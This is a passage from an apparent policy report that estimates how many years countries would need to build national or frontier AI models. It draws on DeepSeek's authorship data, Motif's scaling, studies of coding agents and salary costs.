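DeepSeek is the main evidence that a team doesn't have to hire from American laboratories. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the careers of 223 people named on the company's first five main papers. Only 24% had ever had ties to an American institution, and most of those had spent just one year in the country.

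Their update for the Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford, added two papers and raised the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 whose institution or employer was known, 145 (53.5%) had worked only at Chinese institutions, so most of this group did not need American training.

Of the 31 senior researchers who appear on all seven papers, only ten are known to have spent their whole careers in China, about a third, compared with more than half of the wider group. The 80 authors with any American affiliation were also the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. Foreign experience may therefore have mattered more in the senior group than the overall figure suggests, though an affiliation can mean anything from a short visit to a full doctorate.

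Researchers trained at home can also be experienced. The median member of the 31 had about 1,200 citations by 2026, up from 700 a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from the success of DeepSeek's own papers, so the 700 figure better reflects their work before R1. Citations measure influence among researchers but are a poor guide to who could repair a failing cluster.

China also has far more people to choose from. Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to an Economist analysis cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. DeepSeek could pick a few hundred people from this pool. Its success shows that a country can train such a team at home if it already has many strong graduates and companies where they can practise. South Korea, Canada and the larger European countries have some of both, but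 a smaller country would struggle to find 30 such people free to join the same project.

### Learning by building

A team can also start with good engineers who have never trained a large model and let them make mistakes on small ones first. Motif's models grew from 2.6 billion parameters to 12.7 billion and then 314 billion in little more than a year. The last step was smaller than it looks, because Motif 3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, but the team still had to learn to balance hundreds of billions of parameters across experts and chips.

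A government could afford three practice pre-training runs like Motif 3's, which would cost roughly $10 million in total. The work between runs is slower, because engineers have to prepare data, work out what failed and test changes. A reasonable guess is that a new team would need about a year per model generation, and that after two or three generations it would have the experience Mistral's founders started with. Even Microsoft went through five major versions of its base model's design.

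Forming a capable team depends on people staying. The 31 people named on all of DeepSeek's main papers carried what they learned from each model to the next. A country that pays for one showpiece model and then lets the team disperse will have to start again. Korea runs this risk every time its contest eliminates a team.

### Coding agents as extra staff

AI agents can already write training code, launch experiments and search logs, which a small team has too few people to do. If agents replaced enough scarce engineers, a country would need less time to assemble a team.

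Studies of earlier tools give mixed support. In one, summarised by Stanford HAI, software developers using GitHub's coding assistant completed 26% more proposed changes. Another found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI, but the researchers could not repeat the result later and thought programmers in late 2025 were probably faster with AI than those in the original study. Less experienced workers often gained most, which is encouraging for a new team. But engineers who relied heavily on AI while learning an unfamiliar tool worked no faster and learned less. These studies tested much weaker systems than the agents of late 2026, so they probably understate the gain in output. Relying on AI could still limit learning, because a team that lets agents fix every failed run may never find out why runs fail.

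Agents also cannot shorten the training runs. Suppose each generation takes twelve months, five for pre-training on a small cluster and seven for other work. If agents halved the other work, a generation would take eight and a half months, and three generations would still take just over two years, instead of three.

The best agents belong to the companies a new laboratory would compete with. Leicht says Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models to develop frontier language models, and he thinks other companies might follow. He suggests buying access from a less restrictive company, or offering to run the agents in the coalition's own data centres. He also argues that a fast follower will never have agents good enough to keep up, because the leading companies' agents speed up their own work most.

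This is a serious problem for a project that aims at the frontier, but less so for a national model, because a team can download an open-weight model that trails the best closed ones by a few months and use it as a coding agent on its own machines. No foreign company can withdraw that agent. A government that distrusts Chinese models would have to check the code carefully or accept a somewhat weaker American model.

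### Estimates for each target

The estimates below cover the time from a firm decision, with money available, to a working model. An experienced core means ten to twenty people who have already trained large models elsewhere. The ranges are judgements based on the cases above, and they assume the project succeeds.

| Target | Years with an experienced core | Years without one |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an open-weight model | ½–1 | 1–2 |
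| Train a national model from scratch | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Become a fast follower | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| Reach the frontier | 3–6 | No basis for an estimate |

Adapting a model takes the least time because the team can download the base model, the training software and many of the training problems. Experienced people could repeat a published recipe within a few months, then work on local data and tests for the rest of the first year. Beginners would need perhaps another year to learn how training runs go wrong.

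A national model with reasoning would take an estimated two to three years, based on the 18 to 27 months that DeepSeek, Mistral and Microsoft took, plus about six months to recruit the core team. A team without experience would take six months to a year to assemble, then need two or three model generations of about a year each, and might lose another year if one failed. Motif's example suggests that the fastest teams could beat this range, but nobody knows how many similar teams have taken longer.

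A fast follower also has to produce successors on time. One strong model can be luck, so the estimate includes another one or two years to produce a second and third. Mistral has shown that it can keep producing them, but Motif has not yet.

The frontier estimate starts from Leicht's figure of two years, which applies only if things go well. Most countries need two to three and a half years to get a large data centre approved and running. The first model would probably still be behind the frontier, and the project might need another year or two to catch up. The estimate also assumes that the coalition has roughly $500 billion and that the US government lets it buy the chips, since more time would not make up for lacking them.

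The estimates for the first two targets depend most on whether an experienced core joins at the start. Without one, training a national model takes one or two years longer, and a country that insisted on training all its specialists from the start of their doctorates would need at least seven years. Such a core is expensive but affordable. Leicht allows $5 million to $8 million a year for each senior researcher, so twenty would cost $100 million to $160 million a year, or 3% to 5% of the $3.5 billion that Korea has set aside for its frontier programme. The government has allotted all of that to chips and data, so the salaries would have to come from the private investors.
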